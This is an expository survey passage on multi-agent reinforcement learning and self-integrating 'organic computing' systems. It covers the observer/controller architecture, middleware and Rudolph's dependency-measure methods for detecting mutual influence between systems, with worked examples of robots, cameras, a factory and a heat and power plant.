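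Collecting more data does not necessarily help. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) emphasises that the changes come from the other agents' structured learning, not from random noise. A learner can average out noise, but old observations of a rival that has since changed its strategy may mislead it. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, add that the problem grows as agents know less about one another's strategies and tends to be worse when they use different learning methods. Both conditions are likely among independently built systems.

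A learner may also credit a good result to the wrong action. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, two agents collect resources for a shared reward. One agent sees a resource and moves away from it just as the other picks one up elsewhere. The shared reward rises, so the first agent may learn that moving away was a good choice.

However, systems that never settle can still perform acceptably. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate the moving target with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players always choose the move that would have beaten the other's last one. If they start with rock against paper, they repeat a cycle of six combinations forever. But each player wins every second round, which is no worse on average than choosing at random. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, similarly reports that agents that ignore one another's learning may never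 converge except in special settings, yet can perform satisfactorily in practice. Whether this is good enough depends on the application, since a power grid, for example, can't tolerate large swings even if they average out.

### When coupling helps

Coupling can also correct errors faster. If the two room controllers start with errors of 1 and −1, one room too warm and the other too cold, each step leaves a tenth of the error, compared with half without the coupling.

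Interaction can even stabilise a system that fails alone. Suppose a badly set controller's error grows by 10% a step, while its neighbour halves its own error each step. Each step also adds 0.4 times the first error to the second, and subtracts 0.4 times the second error from the first. Both errors then die out, by about 16% a step on average, because the neighbour's effect counteracts the growth. If both cross-effects were positive, the errors would instead grow by about 30% a step. With opposite signs, the pair is stable for cross-effects between about 0.22 and 0.67. Weaker ones cannot stop the growth, and stronger ones cause growing swings.

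Tomforde and colleagues count power grid stability among the benefits of combining systems, since no single plant could provide it. Combining controllers also helped in the data centre, where all five with coordination saved 64% of the blade servers' power, compared with 48% for the workload controller alone and 23% for the other four.

Learning systems can also benefit, as Cakar found with simulated robots that tried to keep a moving target in view. The target moved twice as fast as the robots. Each robot tried to increase its own number of sightings by adjusting how strongly it kept away from the others. With this setting at zero, the robots bunched together and trailed behind the target without observing it. When they adapted the setting, they spread out and tracked the target together, even though each robot's change altered the best setting for the others.

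The conditions were favourable, since all the robots were alike and spreading out helped each one reach its goal. The robots that failed did not try to keep apart, so the comparison does not show whether learning would beat a well-chosen fixed setting.

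## The parts of a system that integrates itself

Two coupled systems can manage an influence only if at least one of them detects it. In 2016 Tomforde and colleagues proposed an architecture for systems that detect and manage such influences while running. In it, each system has an enlarged observer and controller. The systems also share communication software, known as middleware, which they use to find one another and exchange descriptions of themselves.

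The paper describes the parts and the information that passes between them but gives no worked example, so this one uses the heat and power plant from the 2014 paper by Tomforde and colleagues. Suppose the plant produces 0.8 MW of electricity with every megawatt of heat, and the heating network raises its request from 5 to 6 MW of heat. The plant's electrical output then rises from 4 to 4.8 MW, and the local power grid receives 0.8 MW more than its operator had planned for.

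Suppose also that the grid has an observer and a controller of the proposed kind, and that the controller can change how fast a large battery charges. The controller's reward is the negative of the gap between planned and actual supply, so the surplus lowers it from 0 to −0.8. The plant may have its own observer, but if the plant's reward depends only on delivering heat, that observer will record the evening as a success. The problem appears in the grid's reward even though it starts outside the grid.

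### The observer

The grid's observer monitors power flows, the battery's charge and the outdoor temperature. It also gets a list of neighbouring systems from the middleware. An observation model specifies which values to read, how often and how precisely, and the controller can change this model. On an ordinary day, one reading of the plant's output every 15 minutes may be enough. After an unexpected event, the controller can switch to one reading a minute, which takes more storage and computing.

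However, the observation model can only select from available data. The grid has a meter on the plant's cable but none on the heating network's pipes, so its observer detects the surplus but not the request for heat that caused it.

The observer preprocesses raw readings to remove noise and gaps. One standard method the paper names is exponential smoothing, where each new estimate is a weighted average of the latest reading and the previous estimate. If the latest reading has a weight of 0.3, a jump from 4 to 4.8 MW first appears as 4.24 MW, then as 4.41 and then as 4.53. Smoothing reduces the effect of a single faulty reading on the controller, but it also delays the detection of a real surplus.

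Next, the observer forecasts how the values will change. A ten-minute surplus may need no response, while one that lasts all evening could fill the battery. The paper suggests running several forecasting methods and learning which combination works best.

Another component searches for mutual influences by looking for statistical relations between the neighbours' behaviour and the grid's performance. In this case it should find that the grid's reward falls when the plant's output rises. A separate component detects emergent behaviour so the controller can suppress harmful patterns and support useful ones.

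The observer also keeps a log of situations and actions so that people can later reconstruct what happened. It then gives the controller the current reward, −0.8, and a description of the situation, which is a list of values such as a plant output of 4.8 MW, a forecast of three more hours at that level and a battery that is 40% full.

### The controller

The controller bases its decisions on three models:

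- **The rule base** links situations to actions and estimates how well each action works. One rule might be to charge the battery at the rate of the surplus if it is less than 80% full, with an expected reward of −0.1.
- **The entity models** describe other systems and predict their behaviour. The model of the plant might predict 0.8 MW of extra electricity for every extra megawatt of heat.
- **The environment model** holds the remaining knowledge, such as how outdoor temperature usually changes overnight.

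The paper defines the environment model as covering everything that neither concerns the system's own status nor is "known to other entities". The quoted phrase is presumably meant to refer to knowledge *about* other entities, since taken literally it would exclude the outdoor temperature as soon as the plant had a thermometer.

Engineers can supply the first versions of these models, and the controller then corrects them from experience. If charging the battery brings a reward of −0.05 instead of the expected −0.1, the controller raises its estimate for that rule. Tomforde and colleagues prefer explicit rules because people can trace the decisions.

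The controller has two separate tasks, which Hähner and colleagues had already distinguished in a short 2015 paper. Behaviour control changes the system's own settings or selects a different algorithm. In the example, it applies the battery rule, which closes most of the gap. If the battery is full and no rule fits, the controller can generate new rules in a sandbox, a simulation where a bad rule does no damage. However, the sandbox's reliability depends on how accurately it models the other systems. If it treats the plant's output as fixed, a rule may work in the simulation but fail once the real plant reacts.

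Structure control changes the system's relations with others. The grid could arrange for the plant to announce its heating schedule an hour ahead, or it could get electricity from a different supplier. The controller chooses a partner based on how much the grid needs a particular input, the partner's location and availability, and trust, which is an estimate of the partner's reliability based on the system's own experience and on reports from others.

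The grid can charge its battery without anyone's permission, but it can get advance notice only if the plant's owner agrees to provide it. The notice would be more useful, because with an hour's warning the grid could empty the battery before the surplus arrives.

Structure control is less developed than behaviour control. The reward shows fairly directly whether a change in behaviour has helped. For changes in structure, the paper names possible measures, including robustness, trustworthiness and the degree of self-organisation, but doesn't explain how to combine them. It also gives no rule for when the controller should seek a new relation instead of adjusting its own settings.

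### The shared middleware

The middleware must let the grid communicate with the plant and the heating network. Tomforde and colleagues assume that the systems already have a cable or wireless connection, the standard internet protocols, and encryption for identifying and authorising each system. They add neighbour discovery, capability descriptions and the exchange of information about trust on top of these.

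#### Neighbour discovery

In this architecture, a system's "neighbours" are all the systems that interact with it directly or influence it indirectly, at any distance. The heating network is therefore a neighbour of the power grid even if no cable or pipe joins them.

In the simplest form of neighbour discovery, a system broadcasts a message and keeps a local list of the systems that reply. It repeats the broadcast regularly because systems join and leave. The paper also proposes borrowing more advanced routines from mobile ad hoc networks, in which devices such as phones or sensors connect to one another without fixed infrastructure.

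These routines, however, only identify which devices are within reach, which is enough for a communication network. For the grid, the problem is to identify which systems affect it. Answering a broadcast is no evidence that a system does, and systems that don't answer may affect the grid a great deal. For example, Windows computers disrupted Skype in 2007, but Skype could have discovered Microsoft's update service through a broadcast only if Microsoft had installed the same middleware.

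Discovery can only supply candidates for the influence detector to examine. If 1,000 systems answer and each has ten settings, the detector has 10,000 settings to compare with the grid's reward. A narrower search requires fewer comparisons but could miss the heating network. The 2016 paper mentions data mining as a way to pick out the most important variables, but calls this more speculative. In their 2018 blueprint, Bellman and colleagues write that it is often formally undecidable which systems could have a relevant impact. They offer no proof, but in practice a system does have to choose where to look before it knows where the influence comes from.

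#### Self-description and a common vocabulary

Each system also publishes a self-description with its capabilities and current status. The plant's might show that it can supply 2 to 8 MW of heat, is now supplying 6 MW and can change its output within 15 minutes. Other systems use these descriptions to find partners, and people can use them to follow what each system is doing.

The middleware needs these descriptions in a form that programs can process. Tomforde and colleagues suggest ontologies, formal vocabularies that define terms and the relations between them. Without one, the heating network might use "output" for heat while the grid uses it for electricity, and the grid's controller would then read 6 MW of heat as 6 MW of electricity. An ontology can define heat output and electrical output separately, but this helps only if both systems use the same ontology or someone has written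 a translation.

The vocabulary also has to change. Suppose the plant's owner adds an electric heater to the hot-water tank, so the plant can absorb surplus electricity as well as generate power. If the ontology defines a power plant as something that only supplies electricity, the plant cannot advertise this new ability, even though the grid needs it. The 2014 paper proposed ontologies that change at run time, but in 2018 Bellman and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not adequately studied how systems could create and share new language.

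Even a perfect vocabulary might not reveal the original problem. A capability description lists what a system can do for others, and the surplus electricity was a side effect of supplying heat to someone else. The plant could accurately describe itself as a heat supplier without mentioning the electricity. To show the coupling in advance, the description would have to include the 0.8 MW of electricity that comes with each megawatt of heat, and somebody would have to realise that this matters to the grid.

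### The overlay network in the 2018 blueprint

In 2018, Bellman and colleagues combined this architecture with other work from the SISSY workshops into a blueprint with three layers. The bottom layer is the physical communication network, and the top layer consists of the individual systems. The middle layer is an overlay network, a set of logical links that the systems form themselves and that provides the middleware's services.

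In the example, the grid, the plant and the heating network are all connected to the internet but have no specific links to one another. Once the grid's controller has traced the surplus to the plant, it can set up an overlay link to the plant and perhaps another to the heating network. The messages still travel over the ordinary internet. If the plant shuts down for the summer, the systems can drop the links without changing the physical network. Structure control can therefore change the overlay quickly, and a map of the overlay's links would show how the systems are currently organised.

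Dropping an overlay link does not affect the physical coupling, though. If the grid stops exchanging messages with the plant, the surplus still arrives, but without warning. To stop the surplus, someone would have to disconnect the plant from the grid or change how it runs.

The blueprint adds self-reflection, in which a system checks its own models for gaps. If the grid's controller has never handled a surplus above 1 MW, it could request data from another system or estimate a response from similar cases before such a surplus occurs.

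Another addition is a higher-level supervisor that can change a system's goals. It comes from a "holonic" design, in which every system has the same kind of interface for reporting its status and changing its goals, so that systems can be nested inside larger ones. Such a supervisor fits well within one company, but less well between a plant and a grid with different owners.

### What the design requires from the owners

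The architecture does not change the internal logic of each system. It requires only interfaces for observing the system and adjusting its configuration, so an owner could add an observer and a controller to an old plant without rewriting its software or revealing it to others.

However, the added controller has little information about how the plant will react. A plant usually has a built-in control that keeps its water tank within a temperature range. If the added controller lowers the output, the built-in control may raise it again, much as the efficiency controller in the data centre could undo a power cap's cuts. A small-gain test also requires limits on each part's reaction, which an interface for changing settings doesn't provide.

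The assumption of common middleware is harder to defend. The systems' owners would have to agree beforehand on message formats, a vocabulary, a way of proving identity and rules about who may read or change what, even though nobody fully planned how the systems interact. The internet protocols show that such agreement is possible, but owners are most likely to seek it where they already know that their systems interact. Unexpected couplings are more likely to arise between groups that never saw a reason to agree.

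The design can still be useful if only some owners adopt it. Without the plant's help, the grid can measure the electricity that arrives, forecast it and charge its battery. It can't read the plant's settings or the request for heat, or arrange for advance notice. Behaviour control therefore keeps much of its value without common middleware, but structure control loses most of it.

Bellman and colleagues recognise the problem in their 2018 paper. They ask what a system would need to make "first contact" with an unfamiliar one, and they distinguish cases where both sides disclose how they work from cases where one does not. When one side does not, they suggest careful experimentation, which for a power grid would need strict limits.

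A plant's owner could also exploit common middleware by publishing false settings to hide the plant's influence and avoid paying for the surplus. In their 2021 review, Bellman and colleagues list attacks on influence detection among the unsolved security problems.

### Which parts researchers have built

The 2016 paper reports no experiment with the architecture and leaves its development and demonstration to future work, but many of the parts already existed separately. Standard methods could handle preprocessing and forecasting. For the other main parts, the table compares what Tomforde and colleagues could draw on in 2016 with the gaps that Bellman and colleagues reported in 2018 and 2021.

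| Part | Available in 2016 | Gap reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Influence detection | A first algorithm, published in 2015 | Needs to run much faster (2021) |
| Behaviour control | Rule-based learning from earlier organic systems | How to weigh conflicting goals (2021) |
| Structure control | Possible measures of integration status | Benchmarks and baselines (2021) |
| Trust | Several published methods | Reduces each partner to a single value (2021) |
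| Neighbour discovery | Broadcasts and routines from mobile networks | How to decide which systems are relevant (2018) |
| Capability description | Ontologies | How to create and share new terms (2018) |

The observer/controller design has run a real but small heat and power plant. Mauser (2017), in *Multi-modal Building Energy Management*, extended an earlier version of the design into a system for managing a building's energy. Software drivers translate between the system and each device, so the devices can keep their own internal controls. Mauser installed the system in a laboratory home in Karlsruhe, where it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card.

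In a two-day test in December 2016, the system scheduled the plant and the household appliances on the first day and was switched off on the second. The home used 27% of the plant's electricity on the first day and 6% on the second. The weather and the demand for hot water differed between the days, so Mauser also recalculated the second day with the first day's plant output, which raised the second day's share to 11%. Compared with these recalculated figures, the system cut the net cost of electricity by 28%, but the total cost including gas by only about 9%.

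Two days in one home are weak evidence for the size of the savings, but they show that an added observer and controller can coordinate a plant with other devices through interfaces alone. The system did little to reduce the surplus sent to the grid. The home still exported 73% of the plant's electricity, partly because the plant was too large for the home. In simulations, an electric heater in the water tank raised the share of locally generated electricity used on site by about 20 to 50 percentage points.

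The test did not cover the harder parts of the 2016 architecture. One system managed every device, so the devices did not need to discover one another, detect hidden influences or agree on a vocabulary. The grid affected the home only through electricity prices. Mauser warns that if prices fell far enough, many such homes might move their consumption to the same hours. A controller managing a single home could not detect that it was contributing to this.

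An approach called "Wrappings" comes closer to the self-descriptions in the architecture. It keeps explicit information about every component and its connections, and programs use this information to combine components while the system runs. An addition called a "brain patch" is meant to bring older systems into the scheme. According to the 2021 review, researchers had tested Wrappings in several small testbeds but had not shown that it was robust or worked at large scale. Architectures for decentralised self-integration across different domains were also still being researched, according to the review, although the basic methods of adaptation seemed mostly reusable.

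Later work has developed single parts or proposed further plans. *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites the 2016 architecture and addresses one part of it, influence detection. Gruhl, Tomforde and Sick (2022) outlined a vision of self-aware microsystems, small connected devices that would adapt to changing surroundings and could contribute to self-integration. The programme of the *12th International Workshop on Self-Improving System Integration* (SISSY, 2025) included an architecture for a fleet of autonomous water taxis and a roadmap for vessels that share what they perceive, both labelled "vision". The workshop's call for papers still describes integrating several self-organising systems as a difficult challenge, in almost the same words Bellman and colleagues used in 2018.

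## Measuring the influence of one system on another

Before the power grid can arrange for advance notice from the heat and power plant, its observer must discover that the plant's output affects the grid's reward. *A Mutual Influence Detection Algorithm for Systems with Local Performance Measurement* (Rudolph, Tomforde and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method for this, which Rudolph extended in the 2020 dissertation. A system records its own reward and the settings of other systems, then checks which of those settings its reward varies with.

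The method needs the other systems' settings but not their goals, rewards or control programs, so it also works with old machines that do not adapt. The settings must be in absolute form. For a battery, "charging at 1 MW" is usable, but "charging 0.2 MW faster" is not, because its effect depends on the previous rate. The system looking for influences also needs its own reward. If every system receives the same reward, the method can show only which systems affect the common result.

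### The five steps

Take a network of cameras that pan, tilt and zoom, and suppose they have to build three-dimensional models of passing objects. At least two cameras must see an object at the same time, so the best direction for one camera depends on where the others are pointing. Camera 1 would go through these steps:

1. Observation: Camera 1 records its own pan, tilt and zoom, along with its reward, which is the number of objects it currently sees together with another camera.
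2. Distribution: The cameras send one another their settings.
3. Estimation: Camera 1 calculates how strongly its reward varies with each setting of each other camera. For this it uses a dependency measure, such as a correlation coefficient.
4. Evaluation: Camera 1 decides which of these values are high enough to indicate an influence.
5. Adaptation: An engineer or a learning algorithm takes the influencing settings into account when choosing Camera 1's own.

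Engineers can estimate influences once, using records from a prototype, or the systems can estimate them repeatedly while running. *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning* describes the second approach, in which each system adds an observation at every step but estimates influences only after it has collected enough observations.

The cameras could exchange rewards instead of settings. Camera 2 would then calculate its own influence on Camera 1. Rudolph points out that this can reduce network traffic, since a reward is a single number and a configuration may contain many. But it works only if the systems trust one another and are willing to do the calculation. A power plant's owner, for example, would have little reason to calculate how much the plant disrupts the grid.

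A dependency measure calculated from a limited number of samples is rarely exactly zero, even when one system has no influence on another. Engineers can set a fixed threshold, but they may not know which one suits their application. Ranking the other systems by their values avoids a threshold, but some system always comes first, even if none has any influence.

Rudolph's other option is to compare the real system with a notional one, which is simulated, has the same possible settings, chooses among them at random and has no effect on anything. If the measure gives 0.08 for a real neighbour and 0.07 for the notional one, the 0.08 could easily be chance. An influence is more likely if the value for the notional system is only 0.01.

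One notional system makes a weak test, though. A real system without influence differs from the notional one only by chance, so it will get the higher value about half the time. A better test would simulate 999 notional systems and require the real one to score higher than all of them, which a system without influence would do only once in 1,000 tries. This amounts to calculating a p-value, which Rudolph mentions as a possible addition. Even then, checking a grid of 10,000 settings would produce about ten false alarms.

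### Dependency measures

Rudolph, Hihn and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Dependency Measures for the Detection of Mutual Influences*, tested several measures for the estimation step, and the dissertation uses seven. The best known is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the other system's setting at step i, yᵢ is the reward at that step, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. A negative value can indicate as strong an influence as a positive one, so a system should compare absolute values.

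Pearson's coefficient is quick to calculate but reliably detects only straight-line relations. If the settings 1, 2, 3 and 4 bring rewards of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, r is only 0.82, even though a higher setting always brings a higher reward. Rank correlations handle this case better because they use only the order of the values. Spearman's version applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Kendall's version takes the number of sample pairs in which the higher setting has the higher reward, subtracts the number in which it has the lower reward, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both give 1 in this example and are still fairly quick to calculate, but they ignore how much the reward changes.

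None of these three measures can detect a relation that rises and then falls by the same amount. Suppose a neighbouring camera points left, ahead or right equally often, and Camera 1 earns a reward of 1 when the neighbour points ahead and 0 otherwise. If the directions are coded as −1, 0 and 1, all three coefficients are 0, even though the neighbour's direction determines the reward.

Distance correlation can detect such relations, and any other kind of dependency, by comparing the distance between each pair of settings with the distance between the corresponding rewards. However, it needs the distances between all pairs of samples, about 50 million for 10,000 samples. Rudolph considers it unsuitable for updating step by step as new samples arrive.

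Mutual information takes a different approach, based on probabilities:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of a setting x and a reward y. If the two are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y), so every logarithm is 0 and so is the total. Otherwise, the total is the number of bits by which knowing the setting reduces uncertainty about the reward. In the neighbouring camera example, the total is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the reward.

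A system can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each combination occurs, and it can update the counts at every step. Mutual information also works for settings that have no natural order, such as a choice of tools.

Counting fails for an exact pan angle, however, because the same value rarely occurs twice. An engineer can sort the angles into bins by hand, but the result may depend heavily on the choice of bins. Continuous mutual information can be estimated without bins from the distances between each sample and its nearest neighbours.

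The maximal information coefficient chooses the bins automatically by trying different grids on the data, dividing the mutual information for each grid by the highest value that grid allows, and keeping the best result. The number of cells in a grid must stay below a limit, usually the number of samples to the power of 0.6 (Mumbuveetil Sasankan, 2018, *Mutual Influences in Interwoven Systems and their detection*). For 2,000 samples, this allows up to 95 cells. Without a limit, every sample could have its own cell, and almost any data would seem to show a strong relation. Trying every grid would take too long, so programs use an approximation, and they cannot update the result step by step.

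An influence can score high on these measures and still have little effect on the reward. A neighbour that switches a system's reward between 1 and 0 has the same mutual information as one that switches it between 1 and 0.999. Rescaling the reward leaves the correlation coefficients unchanged too. The grid would therefore need to estimate separately how much reward it loses before deciding whether to act on the plant's influence.

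### Two robots and a box

Rudolph's simplest example has two robots, A and B, and a box that is too heavy for either to move alone. Each robot can push or pull. If both push, the box moves forward and each robot gets a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0. Suppose each robot chooses at random, with equal probability and independently of the other. A's reward and B's action then occur together with these probabilities:

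| | B pushes | B pulls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's reward is 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A's reward is 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each cell contributes one term to the mutual information:

- Reward 1, B pushes: 0.25 × log₂[0.25 / (0.25 × 0.5)] = 0.25
- Reward 0, B pushes: 0.25 × log₂[0.25 / (0.75 × 0.5)] ≈ −0.15
- Reward 0, B pulls: 0.5 × log₂[0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5)] ≈ 0.21
- Reward 1, B pulls: 0, because this never happens

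The total is about 0.31 bits, which is how much knowing B's action reduces the uncertainty about A's reward. When B's action is unknown, that uncertainty is 0.81 bits. If B pulls, the reward is certain to be 0. If B pushes, the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing B's action therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits. Pearson's coefficient, with pushing coded as 1 and pulling as 0, is 0.58.

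These numbers indicate an influence only because B chooses at random, as in a randomised experiment, so no outside cause can affect both B's action and A's reward. For the plant and the grid, however, cold weather may both raise the plant's output and make demand for electricity harder to predict. The output and the grid's reward could then vary together even if the plant had no effect on the grid. Systems that are learning can also produce false correlations.

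In the experiment, the robots did not know the probabilities, so they had to estimate the influence from samples. Rudolph ran it 100 times and checked how often each measure gave a higher value for B than for a notional robot. Most runs were correct after 15 steps. After 40 steps, all the measures except continuous mutual information were correct in every run.

Continuous mutual information also detected the influence eventually, but it is poorly suited to this problem because only three combinations of action and reward ever occur. Many samples are therefore identical, and the distances between nearest neighbours carry little information.

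### Two robots and a saw

The plain measure fails on a two-man saw, which is only slightly more complicated. In its left position, the saw moves only if the left robot pushes and the right robot pulls. In its right position, they must do the opposite. Each robot gets a reward of 1 if the saw moves and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose again that both robots choose at random, so that the saw is in each position half the time. The left robot's reward and the right robot's action then have these probabilities:

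| | Right robot pushes | Right robot pulls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left robot's reward is 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Left robot's reward is 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every cell equals the product of its row and column totals (for example, 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125), so all the logarithms are 0. The mutual information is therefore also 0, although neither robot can move the saw without the other. Pulling helps in one position and pushing in the other, so the two effects cancel out.

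The influence appears once the left robot separates its samples by its own action. When it pushes, the saw can move only if the right robot pulls:

| When the left robot pushes | Right robot pushes | Right robot pulls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left robot's reward is 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Left robot's reward is 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

These are the probabilities from the box example with the columns in a different order, so the mutual information is again 0.31 bits. It is also 0.31 bits when the left robot pulls.

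Statisticians call this calculation conditioning. They weight each result by how often its case occurs and add the weighted results, which here gives 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.31 bits. Rudolph states this formula but adds the two values without the weights and reports 0.62 bits.

An example from Mumbuveetil Sasankan shows why the sum cannot be an amount of information. Two systems each choose between two settings, and one of them earns a reward of 1 if the settings match and 0.5 if they differ. The plain mutual information between that reward and the other system's setting is again 0. Given either value of the rewarded system's own setting, it is 1 bit. The weighted average is therefore 1 bit and the sum is 2 bits, but the reward has only two equally likely values, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit.

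Adding the groups' values instead of averaging them doesn't change how systems rank if their samples fall into the same number of equally large groups, because it multiplies every system's value by the same factor. It does matter when a system uses a fixed threshold or compares neighbours that have different numbers of settings, because the sum grows with the number of groups. Adding the values also adds up the groups' errors. Suppose a system divides 3,000 samples into 32 groups, and the setting and the reward each have two values. Even with no influence, chance would produce about 0.008 bits per group, or about 0.25 bits in total, which is not far below the real influence in the box example.

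Conditioning on the position of the saw would work as well as conditioning on the left robot's action, and conditioning on both would raise the result to 0.5 bits. However, the dissertation separates the samples only by settings, and the saw's position is not a setting of either robot.

Rudolph also ran the saw experiment 100 times. Without conditioning, the measures ranked the real robot above the notional one in only 30% to 50% of runs. Guessing would give 50%, but ties were common and Rudolph counted them as failures. With conditioning, the ranking was almost always correct after 30 steps, or about 90 steps for continuous mutual information.

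### Three cameras

The camera experiments are closer to a real application. Rudolph simulated three cameras that built three-dimensional models, using the same reward as in the description of the five steps. Cameras 1 and 2 could see some of the same ground, but Camera 3 was too far away to see any ground that they could. At every step, each camera chose its pan, tilt and zoom at random. A result counted as correct if Camera 2 appeared to influence Camera 1 more than Camera 3 did.

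In one scene, all the objects passed between Cameras 1 and 2. After a few hundred steps, most measures ranked the influence of pan and tilt correctly in all ten runs. Continuous mutual information and the maximal information coefficient took somewhat longer. Zoom had a weaker effect because it usually changed the size of the reward, not whether there was one. Only the maximal information coefficient detected zoom's influence fairly reliably.

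Rudolph then left the cameras in place and changed the objects' paths so that they passed all around the cameras. No measure now reliably detected the influence of Camera 2's pan within 2,000 steps, and Pearson's coefficient also missed the tilt. The likely reason is the same as with the saw. Pointing Camera 2 north helps Camera 1 when Camera 1 also points north, but not when it points south. Averaged over all the directions Camera 1 might point, no direction for Camera 2 is much better than the others.

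Conditioning on exact angles would leave hardly any samples in each group, so Rudolph divided the range of each setting in half. To measure the influence of Camera 2's pan, the program split the samples by Camera 2's tilt and zoom and by Camera 1's pan, tilt and zoom. These five settings give 2⁵ = 32 groups. The program calculated the dependency within each group and added the results. The problems with pan and tilt then disappeared, even though 2,000 samples leave only about 60 per group.

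Halving a range is crude and may not always work. Suppose 0° is north, 180° is south, and the program divides Camera 1's pan at these two angles. Pan angles of 10°, just east of north, and 170°, just east of south, would fall in the same group, and their effects could still cancel. Dividing the range at 90° and 270° would separate them, but there is no reason to choose those angles before the influence has been detected. Rudolph recommends trying more parts if two reveal nothing.

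Ten runs is also a small sample. A measure that ranked the cameras correctly only 74% of the time would still get all ten right in about one experiment in 20. The box and saw experiments, with 100 runs each, give much more precise estimates of reliability. Splitting turned a clear failure into success with the cameras, which is good evidence that it helps, but the results are weak evidence that detection is close to perfect.

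### How the groups multiply

Rudolph estimates that a group needs roughly 100 samples, based on a later camera experiment in which 3,000 samples in 32 groups were enough. The number may differ in other applications. Conditioning on the settings of more cameras quickly makes it impossible to collect that many samples for every group. The table shows what measuring the influence of one camera's pan would require if the program halved the range of every other setting and the cameras took one step per second.

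| Cameras included | Other settings | Groups | Samples needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 3,200 | 53 minutes |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 25,600 | 7 hours |
| 4 | 11 | 2,048 | 204,800 | 2.4 days |
| 6 | 17 | 131,072 | 13.1 million | 152 days |

Finer divisions also require many more samples. With four parts per setting instead of two, even two cameras would need 1,024 groups and more than 100,000 samples.

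To save computing time, Rudolph suggests that a system can examine its neighbours one after another, perhaps starting with the nearest. It can also try a faster measure first and use a more powerful one only if the first detects nothing. But neither approach reduces the number of samples needed for conditioning, and a more powerful measure doesn't help with the saw, where the plain mutual information is exactly 0.

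In the experiments, the groups stayed manageable because Rudolph conditioned only on the settings of the two cameras involved. This could miss an influence that several systems exert jointly. Rudolph and Tomforde (2016), in *A Taxonomy for Organic Computing Systems regarding Mutual Influences*, give the example of two robotic arms that hold a workpiece while another robot drills a hole in it. They write that observing the arms separately reveals neither arm's influence.

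That is not always true. Suppose each arm holds the workpiece half the time, at random, and the drilling succeeds only if both arms hold it at once. As in the box problem, each arm by itself has a mutual information of 0.31 bits with the drilling robot's reward. If the drilling required five arms, each would have 0.03 bits, which is weak but detectable with enough samples.

Measuring each arm separately can miss their joint influence completely if their grips have to match. Suppose each arm grips the workpiece at either a high or a low point, and the drilling succeeds only if both choose the same height. Each arm's grip alone then has a mutual information of 0 with the drilling's success. Conditioning on the drilling robot's own settings doesn't help, because the missing information is the other arm's grip.

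Rudolph proposes conditioning on the second system's settings in such cases, but reports no experiment with a joint influence. The drilling robot would also have to identify which two systems to examine together. With 100 other systems, there are 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 groups of three.

### Delayed influence in a factory

So far, each setting has affected the reward in the same step. Rudolph, Hihn and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Discovering Delayed Mutual Influences in Organic Computing Systems*, extended the method to delayed influences. The dissertation illustrates these with a car factory on a river. When its solar panels get no sun, the factory runs a generator that pollutes the water. A fish farm downstream has an electric filter that should run only when the pollution arrives. Comparing the farm's reward with the factory's current behavior would be misleading, because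 the water takes time to flow downstream.

The solution is to run a separate detector for each possible delay. One compares the current reward with the factory's current setting, another with the setting one step earlier, and so on. A high value from the five-step detector suggests an influence with that delay. Testing delays from 0 to 9 takes ten detectors and ten times as many comparisons as testing a single delay, which makes false alarms more likely. A river's speed also changes with the rainfall, so the influence may be spread over several delays and look weak at each.

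Rudolph tested the detectors in a simulated factory with two workstations. Each had an upper and a lower workbench, and a robot moved workpieces from one station to the other. The upper left bench could use tool 1 or 2, the upper right bench could use tool 5 or 6, and either could stay idle. Every workpiece needed tool 2 and then tool 5, and a bench earned a reward of 1 when it used the right tool. A workpiece took five steps to travel from the upper left bench to the upper right one, so the left bench's choice should affect the right bench's reward five steps later.

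All the machines chose at random, and Rudolph ran the simulation 100 times for 700 steps each. At a delay of five steps, Pearson's coefficient and the maximal information coefficient were both higher for the left bench than for a notional bench in every run. The average Pearson coefficient was no more than about 0.14, so the method can detect fairly weak relations. At the other delays, the values were higher for the left bench in about half the runs, as expected by chance.

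Most of the other measures also detected the influence reliably, but continuous mutual information missed it. Conditioning on the right bench's own tool made little difference, probably because the left bench's tool 2 never harms the right bench's chances. Unlike with the saw, there are therefore no opposite effects to cancel out.

The success of Pearson's coefficient also depended on how Rudolph numbered the tools. Rudolph numbered the left bench's options 0 (idle), 1 and 2, and the useful tool was 2, the highest. If the useful tool had been number 1, higher rewards would have gone with the middle number, and Pearson's coefficient and both rank correlations would have been 0 apart from chance variation. Mutual information calculated by counting would not have changed. Rudolph advises caution with measures that treat the numbers of unordered options as distances, and names this form of mutual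 information as the only one sure to avoid the problem.

The claim in the dissertation's abstract that the method "can detect all influences on each of the applications" is true only if an engineer chooses a suitable measure and knows when to split the samples. Continuous mutual information failed in the factory experiment, and every measure missed the pan in the second camera scene until Rudolph split the samples. In the factory, Rudolph also tested only one pair of benches and did not check whether the robot carrying the workpieces influenced them.

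Rudolph built these influences into the simulations, so could recognise each failure and change the measure or the split. The operator of a real grid would see only a low value for the plant, which could mean that the plant has no influence, the measure is unsuitable, the delay is wrong or opposite effects have cancelled out.

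## Detecting influence while the systems are learning

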